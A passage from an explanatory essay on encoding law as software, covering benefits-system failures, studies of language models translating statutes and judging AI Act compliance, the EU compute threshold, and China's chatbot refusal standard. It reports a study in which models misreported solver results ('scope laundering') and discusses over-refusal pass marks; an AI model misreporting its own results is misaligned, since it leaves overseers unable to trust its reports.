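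The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within about ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud. A mismatch suggests that one of the two reports was wrong, but it is poor evidence of which one and cannot show intent. A missing reply from someone who never saw the questionnaire adds no further evidence. Yet the finding could bring a penalty of four times the benefits in question, and the agency collected this penalty from wages and tax refunds.

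Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings that year. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the state's own review found that 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. The error rate was therefore still very high when people were involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between their error rates does not measure exactly how much the staff helped.

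In 2022, Michigan's highest court ruled that claimants could seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The agency could have avoided most of the harm by using MiDAS only to flag mismatches and requiring an official to record evidence of intent. It could also have investigated a few hundred flagged cases by hand before it penalised anyone. With an error rate of 85 percent, a sample of 20 would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

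### Programmers coded the rules wrongly

Colorado replaced several benefits systems with a single one in 2004. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automation in American government, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the new system between September 2004 and April 2007. These rules led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

Under one incorrect rule, Colorado's benefits system denied publicly funded health care to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law imposed on them. Another rule cut off food assistance for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Claimants sued in the year the system launched, but incorrect rules remained in it for years.

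Citron's main objection is that these programmers had in effect changed the law. An agency that wants a new eligibility rule must normally publish a proposal and invite comments, but nobody outside the project saw the rules in the code. Most of the programmers probably did not intend to make policy, but the people who were refused benefits still faced a different rule from the one in the statute.

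Lawyers could have caught the error in the cancer rule by writing test cases for every category of claimant, including people who qualified despite having incomes above the ordinary limit. The state could also have run the old and new systems on the same claims for a few months and investigated any category in which the new system suddenly refused more people.

Australia's compliance framework had the same kind of error in a date calculation. Once people are told what they must do to restart a suspended payment, they have four weeks to do it before DEWR can cancel the payment. The system used the wrong dates and generally cancelled payments too early. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to December 2020, when the department began giving people a separate five business days to respond before a suspension. Staff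 discovered the fault only in September 2024, while changing the system for other reasons.

This error may have affected far more people than the one involving 964. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in the year before the pause, under the rules that have now resumed. Many of the people affected may also have missed the correct deadline, so the figure is not a count of errors. Testing one case on the last permitted day and another on the day after would have found the fault, provided the tester worked out the starting date from the Act. The AI Act's incident deadlines involve equally simple arithmetic, and the choice of starting date can decide the result there too.

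### A monthly cycle met irregular paydays

The UK recalculates Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes, every month from the wages a claimant received in that month's "assessment period". This works well for people paid once in each period, but it went wrong for Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers, whose paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods.

Suppose an assessment period runs from the 28th of one month to the 27th of the next, and a claimant's payday is the 28th. In June 2020, the 28th was a Sunday, so the employer would pay on Friday the 26th. The period starting on 28 May would then contain two wages, and the period starting on 28 June would contain none.

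The claimant did not merely receive the same total at different times. In 2020, a parent with help for housing costs could earn £292 a month before the benefit began to fall. Above that, each pound of wages reduced it by 63 pence. If the parent earned £1,000 a month, the normal reduction over two months would be

$$2 \times 0.63 \times (1000 - 292) = £892.08$$

With both wages in one period, it would be

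$$0.63 \times (2000 - 292) = £1{,}076.04$$

The parent loses £183.96, which is 63 percent of the £292 allowance that goes unused in the month without wages. This could happen several times a year, and it also made budgeting difficult because the benefit fluctuated while the job stayed the same.

In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected a lower court's reading of the regulations and accepted that the department had applied them as written, counting wages in the period when they arrived. But it held that the minister's failure to make an exception for the affected claimants was irrational, and therefore unlawful. The department had argued that an exception would be costly and would complicate an automated system. The judges did not think this justified leaving the problem in place for probably tens of thousands of claimants.

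A program can therefore match the text of a regulation and still produce an unlawful result, because the regulation itself is defective. To find such a defect, testers have to run the rules on real calendars, including weekends and public holidays, and question any result that changes when a claimant's circumstances do not. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that officials can move a wage into a different assessment period. Such an override would have been worth including from the start.

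### Programmers made choices that nobody noticed

Legal texts often leave small computational questions open, and a programmer has to answer them before the program will run. Some of these choices affect people's payments, though they are neither mistakes nor deliberate policy. In *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), Denis Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani studied such choices by translating France's housing benefit rules into Catala.

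A typical example is the order in which a program applies two rules. Suppose a benefit is payable only if it comes to at least €10 a month, and the state deducts a levy of 0.5 percent from it. A household's benefit comes to €10.02 before the levy and €9.97 after it. If the program applies the minimum before the levy, the household receives €9.97 a month, but if it deducts the levy first, the household receives nothing. Where the law does not give the order, either program is a defensible reading.

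Asking Parliament about every such choice would be impractical, and most change the result by only a few cents. The danger is that nobody outside the project knows a choice exists, so nobody can object. Coppola's study of Italian election law found the same kind of gap in the order of constituencies, where seats in parliament were at stake. Programmers can list every step for which they could not cite a provision. A lawyer can approve the minor ones quickly, and the team can run the alternatives on real cases to see which choices matter.

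### Guidance simplified the law

Agencies also use software to tell people what the law is. The US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers questions and then tells them, for example, whether an expense is deductible. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined this and other tools in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). They use the term "simplexity" for guidance that presents complex law as if it were simple, without explaining the complexity or changing the law.

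For example, a tool might tell a self-employed electrician that nobody can deduct the cost of travelling from home to work. That is the general rule, but the electrician may be able to deduct trips to a temporary work site, and may therefore pay too much tax by relying on the tool. Guidance can also err in the taxpayer's favour, and the taxpayer then risks a bill later, because a court will apply the statute and not the tool's answer.

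Blank and Osofsky worry most about unequal treatment. A wealthy taxpayer can pay an adviser to find the exceptions, while a taxpayer who relies on free government guidance may never learn they exist. These errors are also harder to detect than a wrongful debt, because a taxpayer who misses an exception gets no letter to appeal against and has no reason to suspect an error.

Most people cannot use a complete account of tax law, and the statute alone would help even fewer. The tool could keep its simple answer, add that exceptions exist for temporary work sites, and link to the details. Before release, a lawyer could check each answer against the exceptions in the law, starting with those that affect the most people.

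### The case for automation

Returning every decision to officials will not necessarily reduce mistakes. In Michigan, staff took part in thousands of wrong findings of fraud. In Australia, private employment companies make many of the early decisions in the compliance framework, and the Ombudsman's December 2025 investigation found that a high proportion of these were later overturned. A program will treat the same facts alike even where two officials may differ. It can also pay a straightforward claim in seconds, which matters to someone with no other income.

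A high overall accuracy rate can hide a complete failure in a small category. The compliance framework's software handled the 985 cancellations as its designers intended, and all of them were unlawful. Deloitte estimates that the software processed more than 640,000 cases a month, with no identified error in over 99.9 percent of them, and contrasts this with error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing. The comparison is too generous to the software because the first figure counts only the errors that somebody found, and the second comes from research on work such as building spreadsheets, which is unlike deciding whether to stop someone's benefits.

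The strongest argument for automation is that an agency can correct an error for everyone at once. The government had used averaging throughout Robodebt, so a single admission covered about 433,000 people. If hundreds of officials had made different mistakes, each person would probably have had to discover the problem and appeal separately.

But the error also affects everyone until somebody finds it, and fixing it can introduce another. While correcting the first faults in the compliance framework, DEWR's programmers introduced one that wrongly penalised 73 people and remained in use for six months. Past decisions take much longer to correct than code. If the correct result depends on facts the agency already holds, it can rerun the cases and send refunds. If the law required proof or discretion, the records often lack the relevant facts, and the agency has to ask people about events from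 years earlier.

Automation is easiest to defend when the rules depend on recorded facts and the agency keeps its old data and can trace each result to a legal provision. It is much harder to defend for penalties, because a person who wrongly loses an income may be unable to pay rent long before anyone corrects the program. An official should therefore confirm such decisions, even if the software is usually right.

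### Warning signs and checks

| Failure | Warning sign | Preventive check |
|---|---|---|
| The law changes and the code does not | Staff describe an amendment as making no difference to existing processes | Look up the code linked to the amended provision and test a case that comes out differently under the new wording |
| A convenient calculation replaces the legal test | The data cover a different period, or measure something different, from the test in the law | Work through irregular cases by hand and have a lawyer confirm what evidence the law requires |
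| Code decides a matter of proof | A mismatch or an unanswered letter is enough for a finding of fault | Make an official record the evidence, and investigate a sample of flagged cases before penalising anyone |
| Programmers code a rule wrongly | Refusals rise in one category after a new system starts | Have lawyers write cases for every category and both sides of each deadline, and run the old and new systems side by side |
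| A fixed cycle does not fit people's lives | Payments swing while a person's circumstances stay the same | Simulate several years of real paydays and holidays, and let officials correct the result |
| Programmers make unnoticed choices | Nobody can cite a provision for a rounding rule or the order of two steps | List these choices for a lawyer's approval and run the alternatives on real cases |
| Guidance oversimplifies the law | A tool gives an unqualified answer where the law has exceptions | Compare each answer with the exceptions and tell users where they might apply |

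## Using language models to translate law and judge compliance

A language model can write an encoding of the law, which people then test and run as a program, or it can read a description of an AI system and judge directly whether the system complies. A tester who finds a mistake in an encoding can fix it for every future case. When the model judges cases directly, there is no program to test, so someone has to check its verdicts one at a time.

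### Drafting, running and repairing code

To encode part of the law, a team selects the relevant provisions, including definitions and exceptions from other parts, and has a model draft the rules. The team runs the draft on test cases and has the model fix any failures. Once the cases pass, a person reviews the result.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tried this on 26 US tax forms with some of the newest models. Each model wrote a program with a separate function for every line that a taxpayer has to calculate. The researchers ran each program on completed returns from an open-source tax package and had the model correct its mistakes. They then froze the program and graded it on returns written by accountants, which had not been used for the corrections.

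The table shows the share of returns that were entirely correct. In ordinary repair, the model revises the program after seeing how it ran. In line-by-line repair, the researchers' own method, the model rewrites only the functions that gave a wrong figure.

| Model | Direct answer, with web search | First draft of program | Ordinary repair | Line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
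| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5's first draft was less accurate than its direct answers, so most of the benefit came from running and repairing the code. The line-by-line method did worse than ordinary repair for both Claude models, though it raised the older GPT-5.5 from 37.5 to 95 percent. The percentages appear to be based on 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But even if GPT-6's repaired program had failed on ten additional returns, it would still have got 80 percent right.

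Tax forms are easier to encode than statutes because the tax authority has already put the rules in order and settled many ambiguities. An encoding can also be checked in unusual detail, since a completed return gives the correct figure for every line. Article 73 of the AI Act has nothing comparable. If the test cases rest on a disputed reading, repairing the program to pass them builds that reading into it, as happened in Bae's Korean study.

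### Results on legislation

Three studies tested older models directly on legal texts. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, generated Catala code from French tax and benefits law. Horner and colleagues translated the Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, used GPT-4o to convert the data-breach laws of 13 US states into Python.

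| Study | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenzo and colleagues | Code with valid syntax | 93.3% |
| | Similarity to human-written code (CodeBLEU, out of 100) | 61.2 |
| Horner and colleagues | Match with experts' complete rules (F1, which penalises both missing and surplus rules, out of 1) | 0.74 |
| Singhal and Breaux | Tests passed | 89.4% |
| | Paragraphs that passed every test at the first attempt | 40% |
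| | Paragraphs that passed every test within three attempts | 62.1% |

CodeBLEU, for example, compares the wording and structure of two pieces of code. None of these scores measures the share of legal cases that a program would decide correctly. One French output lost points for writing "on or before 30 April" where the human had written the equivalent "before 1 May". Another ended a housing-benefit rule on 31 December 2023 instead of 30 September, a difference of a few characters that could give claimants the wrong amount for three months. A third left out an exception. Lorenzo and colleagues do not think anyone should use the code as it stands, but they expect it to save time for lawyers and programmers working together.

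In the Australian study, the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, but they often gave the same fact different names in different clauses. For example, one clause lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a condition for that compliance, but none of their rules for the other clauses made the condition true, so the permission could never apply. A reviewer who checked each clause separately could easily miss this error.

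In the Python study, a high average can hide unusable output, because each paragraph had to pass more than 20 tests and a single failure made it wrong. The three-attempt score is also less useful than it looks, because somebody has to recognise the correct attempt. Singhal and Breaux could do so because one of them had already translated all 332 paragraphs by hand. The model was particularly weak at linking provisions, such as marking one as an exception to another, and on average only about a third of the links it produced were correct. The Python code also only labels the parts of each law and does not determine whether a company has to notify anyone.

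GPT-6's results on tax forms suggest that current models would score higher on all three tasks, but higher scores on the same measures would not show whether the programs reach the right legal results.

### Comparing encodings by their decisions

A team without an answer key can still compare several encodings. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each encode ten EU provisions on subjects including data protection, consumer contracts and AI. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to find every combination of facts on which two encodings disagree.

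They explain the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if:

- (a) the retention period has expired;
- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The drafter has left out the word "and" or "or" between (a) and (b). Let $b$ mean that there is a legal basis, $p$ that the period has expired and $e$ that the person has requested erasure. Two encodings of "may keep the data" are

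$$A = b \land \neg(p \lor e) \qquad\qquad B = b \land \neg(p \land e)$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". In encoding A, either ground is enough to require deletion, while encoding B requires both. If there is a legal basis, they give these results:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
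| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

The encodings disagree when there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. A person can find this by hand with three conditions, but 30 conditions have more than a billion combinations. The solver therefore finds one disagreement and drops every fact that doesn't affect it. It then excludes every case that fits the shorter pattern and searches again, until no disagreements remain.

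A language model then turns a pattern into a story, so that a lawyer can answer a question about it without reading any logic. In the example, a hospital holds a patient's records on a legal basis, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not requested erasure. The question is whether the hospital may keep the records.

The real encodings did not share a list of conditions, so Vernie and Grabmair first had Claude Opus 4.6 match the conditions that meant the same thing. Where one encoding divided a condition more finely than the other, they ignored the extra detail. They excluded pairs with too little in common, leaving 304 of the possible 360.

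About half of those pairs disagreed on at least one case. Encodings with similar structures were not noticeably more likely to reach the same decisions, so a lawyer would learn little about whether two encodings decide cases alike by comparing their structures. The correlation between the share of matched structure and the number of disagreements was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship. Even among the pairs with the most structure in common, 58 percent disagreed on at least one case.

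### The split over Article 5

The most striking disagreement was about the AI Act's ban on systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race or certain other characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

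The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 classed the system as prohibited, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did not. The ninth encoding had no corresponding branch. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the encodings that did not prohibit the system treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while those that did also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Commentators also disagree about the clause, with the Commission's guidelines treating law enforcement as one example within a single exception and civil-society groups arguing for a narrower reading.

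An even split does not by itself show that the law is unclear. In Claude's encoding, the exception applied only if all its conditions were met, while in Gemini's any one was enough. Programmers often confuse the two when a rule contains several negatives, so someone should check whether each result reflects an interpretation of the law or a coding error. The scenario also needs checking because it mentions a medical purpose, which is relevant to the Act's separate ban on inferring emotions at work and in education but not to this ban.

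The models also received only the text of each provision, without the rest of the law or any official guidance. A lawyer who consulted those sources might quickly resolve some of the disagreements.

### Reasoning with a solver

A solver can also apply an encoding to a case, which should prevent mistakes in the reasoning itself. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. For each clause, five models had to decide whether a second statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

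The models first answered directly. They then translated the clause and the statement into logic and answered from their own translation. Finally, the researchers ran the translations through the Z3 solver.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons from its translation | Solver runs the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
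| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver scored low partly because 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's code and 28.7 percent of Llama's never produced a usable result. The solver also often returned "neither" when the statement did follow, because the translation had left out a necessary link that a solver cannot fill in. The result for Claude is less certain. The individual errors listed for its solver runs add up to 12 percent, but the overall results give 25.5 percent. If the lower figure is correct, the solver would have scored higher than the model.

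The answer key required strict logical support, which is not the same as good legal reasoning. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Many lawyers would probably conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but the researchers answered "neither" because the clause does not establish that the agreement states the purpose.

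More worryingly, when the researchers asked the models to run the solver themselves, the models sometimes reported a definite answer even though actually running the code gave "neither". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and report rates from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent when invalid code is excluded. A team should therefore run the solver outside the model and keep its output.

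Wang and colleagues also suggest a better use of lawyers' time. When the solver returns "neither", it can search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result. In the example, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which is much easier than reviewing the whole translation.

### Judging compliance directly

To judge compliance, a language model reads documents about an AI system and gives a verdict. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) built *AIReg-Bench* to test this for the AI Act. Real technical documentation is rarely public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. The systems covered eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and each excerpt addressed one of five articles of the Act, including Article 15.

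The model first described a system, then planned whether and how the system would breach the article, and finally wrote the excerpt. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, labelled the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5.

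The experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Three experts gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5 for its risk management. The researchers compared each model's scores with the median expert score. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with an agreement of 0.863, and its scores were within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

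The two figures don't show that the model is more reliable than the experts, because they use different statistics and because taking the median of three scores removes much of the variation between individuals. Some models also tended to give higher compliance scores than the experts did. The weakest, o3-mini, scored 54.2 percent of excerpts higher than the experts did and 1.7 percent lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, this bias shrank but its agreement with the experts got worse.

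All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the test is weak evidence of how well any model would assess real documentation. The excerpts are short, and a model planned most of their faults, whereas a real file may run to hundreds of pages, contradict itself, and omit the provider's most damaging test result. The excerpts also describe evidence without supplying it, so if one reports 96 percent accuracy, neither the expert nor the model can check that figure. And a provider that knows a model will read its documents can write them to get a favorable assessment.

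Deciding which verdict is correct is harder. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that an earlier experiment had given to 61 US federal judges. The question was which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the expected result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

In half the versions, a rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran acknowledge that judges who chose the other state may have been using the discretion the standard gave them. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it can apply a rule, but under the standard it shows only that the model agreed with the experimenters. A model that judges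 whether accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15 could be just as consistent and still be wrong.

### Using several models

A team that relies on one model should at least run it more than once. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment in which some models, asked the same legal questions repeatedly, gave inconsistent answers to up to half of them. Rerunning a model cannot reveal a misreading it makes every time, so comparing encodings by models from different developers is more informative. A few extra drafts also cost little compared with a lawyer's time.

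The team should send each disagreement between models to a lawyer rather than settle it by majority vote, since the models split evenly on Article 5 and the majority was wrong in the earlier bankruptcy experiment. The lawyer may find a simple mistake. In a scenario about a gym contract, for example, the solver exposed an error by Kimi K2.5, which had required two conditions when either was enough.

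One objection to comparing encodings from different models is that models trained on the same commentary will make the same mistakes. The gym contract example supports this objection. Kimi and GLM-5.1 both defined a term that was not individually negotiated as one drafted in advance, although EU law gives advance drafting only as one case of such a term. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal the error because both contained it.

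Something similar could easily happen with Article 73, because the Commission's draft guidance omits the deployer's awareness when it restates the deadlines. If the models had all learned from summaries of the guidance, they might all leave out the deployer's awareness too, and the solver would find no disagreement.

Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of misreading a provision. All three will misread it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same errors. Vernie and Grabmair cannot estimate where real models fall between these extremes, because their method has no answer key. The possibility of shared errors is therefore a strong objection to trusting agreement between models, but disagreements are still worth investigating.

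Some precautions reduce the risk. A lawyer can write test cases from the statute before seeing any model's output. The team can supply the current official text, since a model's training data may predate the July 2026 amendment. A person can write a separate encoding of the few provisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What a person still has to sign

Asking a person to approve the finished code is not enough. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person accepted a language model's incorrect translations of three out of four statements and found the errors only while preparing the paper. One program was supposed to measure the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, but it measured along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. The model was from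 January 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer can still overlook an error in code that runs and looks sensible.

For an encoding, a named lawyer should sign the list of provisions and their versions, the expected result of each test case, the reading chosen wherever the encodings disagreed, and any extra assumption a solver needed. Another lawyer can check these specific legal decisions without knowing how to program.

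When asked to judge compliance directly, a language model can help by pointing out missing documents and drafting a provisional assessment. The person who signs the assessment should decide whether requirements with open-ended terms such as "appropriate" are met. That person should also look at the test results behind the documentation, because the model has seen only the provider's description of them.

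## Choosing a measure and a threshold

A person who has to decide whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate" can judge each system separately, or someone can settle part of the question in advance by setting a number. To set one, they have to choose a *stand-in measure*, a quantity they can measure in place of the property the law cares about. They also have to say how to measure it, where the threshold lies and what follows on each side. The EU's rule for the most capable general-purpose models involves all of these choices:

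| Decision | The EU's choice |
|---|---|
| Property | "High-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| Stand-in measure | The number of arithmetic operations used to train the model |
| Method | Commission guidelines on what to count and how to estimate it |
| Threshold | More than $10^{25}$ operations |
| Above it | The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties, unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception |
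| Below it | Only the ordinary duties apply, unless the model qualifies on other grounds |

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the training compute of many large language models:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the adjustment. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens,

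$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

With 8 trillion tokens, the result is $0.96 \times 10^{25}$. The two models would probably perform similarly, but the Act presumes only the first to have high-impact capabilities. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count in the formula would overstate their compute. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the average fraction of that speed the chips achieved.

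Either way, the provider needs to be confident only that its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports $0.96 \times 10^{25}$ may have used anything from 0.67 to $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. For any reported figure between about 0.77 and $1.43 \times 10^{25}$, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The European Commission nevertheless asks providers to report their estimates to two significant figures.

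The rules on what to count can also change the result. Suppose the provider of the 8-trillion-token model had another model of the same size write 2 trillion tokens of text and kept only the best for training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds $0.08 \times 10^{25}$ and brings the total to $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. The guidelines include the compute used to write the discarded text. But they exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so publishing the text would bring the total back to $0.96 \times 10^{25}$ without changing the model.

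The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities while its provider counts little of the compute that produced them. Excluding safety evaluations is easier to defend, since counting them would give providers near the threshold a reason to test less.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

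A provider that argues its model is an exception must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not count as grounds for an exception, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. If the argument is accepted, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

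A program should therefore return "presumed to have high-impact capabilities", with a notification deadline, rather than "has systemic risk". It also has to run early, because the two-week notification period starts when the provider knows that the model *will* cross the threshold, and the guidelines call for a compute estimate before the main training run begins. A program run only on the final compute total could miss the deadline by months.

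### How well compute tracks risk

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its guidelines illustrate this with their lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech can use ten times that amount in training. The Commission based the threshold partly on eight real models. One with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, while one with 600 million is above it because the smaller model was trained on far more text.

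The higher threshold has also aged. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as amended in July still gives the figure as $10^{25}$.

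Whether to raise or lower a training-compute threshold depends on what it is meant to capture. If developers learn to build the same capability with half the compute, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall by half. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. As leading developers use more compute, a threshold meant to pick out their models has to rise. A fixed threshold brings in more models that are well behind the leaders and misses efficient or distilled models that may be dangerous. Training compute also leaves out the extra computation a model can use while answering, which can make the model much more capable.

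Compute still has an advantage over any capability test because a provider can estimate it before the model exists. This makes it a reasonable trigger for closer review, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Pass marks in China's standard

China has written pass marks for the behaviour of chatbots and other generative AI services into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and supports the official registration of such services. It lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting subversion of state power to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. A provider builds banks of test questions around them and draws random samples:

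| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard also requires tests of training data. At least 96 percent of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, as must at least 98 percent of a larger sample checked by software.

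The two refusal tests work well as a pair because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and ethnicity, where a cautious provider might otherwise block whole topics.

The 90 percent mark is weaker because it averages across all the risks. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14, which include breaches of privacy and harm to someone's health. In a bank of 2,000, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on nine of those 14 risks and still pass with 91 percent. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though it would require many more questions. The mark is also a poor measure of how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers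 and most users' questions are not.

Providers write their own questions, so they can make the test easier. The standard calls for monthly updates to the question banks, but the new questions can be easy. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If a provider uses the same questions for its assessment, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

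The legal status of the numbers has changed. The 2024 predecessor, TC260-003 (translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET), used the same pass marks for responses and refusals and made them all assessment requirements. The new standard keeps the 90 percent mark in its main text but moves the refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no tolerance for error. The rates in the appendix allow some errors, so a real model could meet them.

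The 2024 document also told providers to act, for example by suspending the service, against anyone who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard drops these numbers and lets each provider choose its own and announce it to users. Providers can adapt the rule to their service, but the same behaviour can now lead to a suspension on one service and not on another.

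### A published number without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects candidates is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

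If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women, the ratio for women is $42/60 = 0.70$. Long-standing US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law still applies. A compliance predicate for Local Law 144 checks that the audit exists, is recent enough and is public, and its result does not depend on the ratio.

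Applicants, journalists and regulators can make the judgement that the law leaves open only if employers publish their audit reports. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, since the published figure could help someone suing it for discrimination.

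### Thresholds that the provider sets

For high-risk systems, the AI Act leaves providers to propose their own thresholds. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically before and after a provider releases a system. For robustness, they calculate the threshold as

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

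where $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, in future, a harmonised standard.

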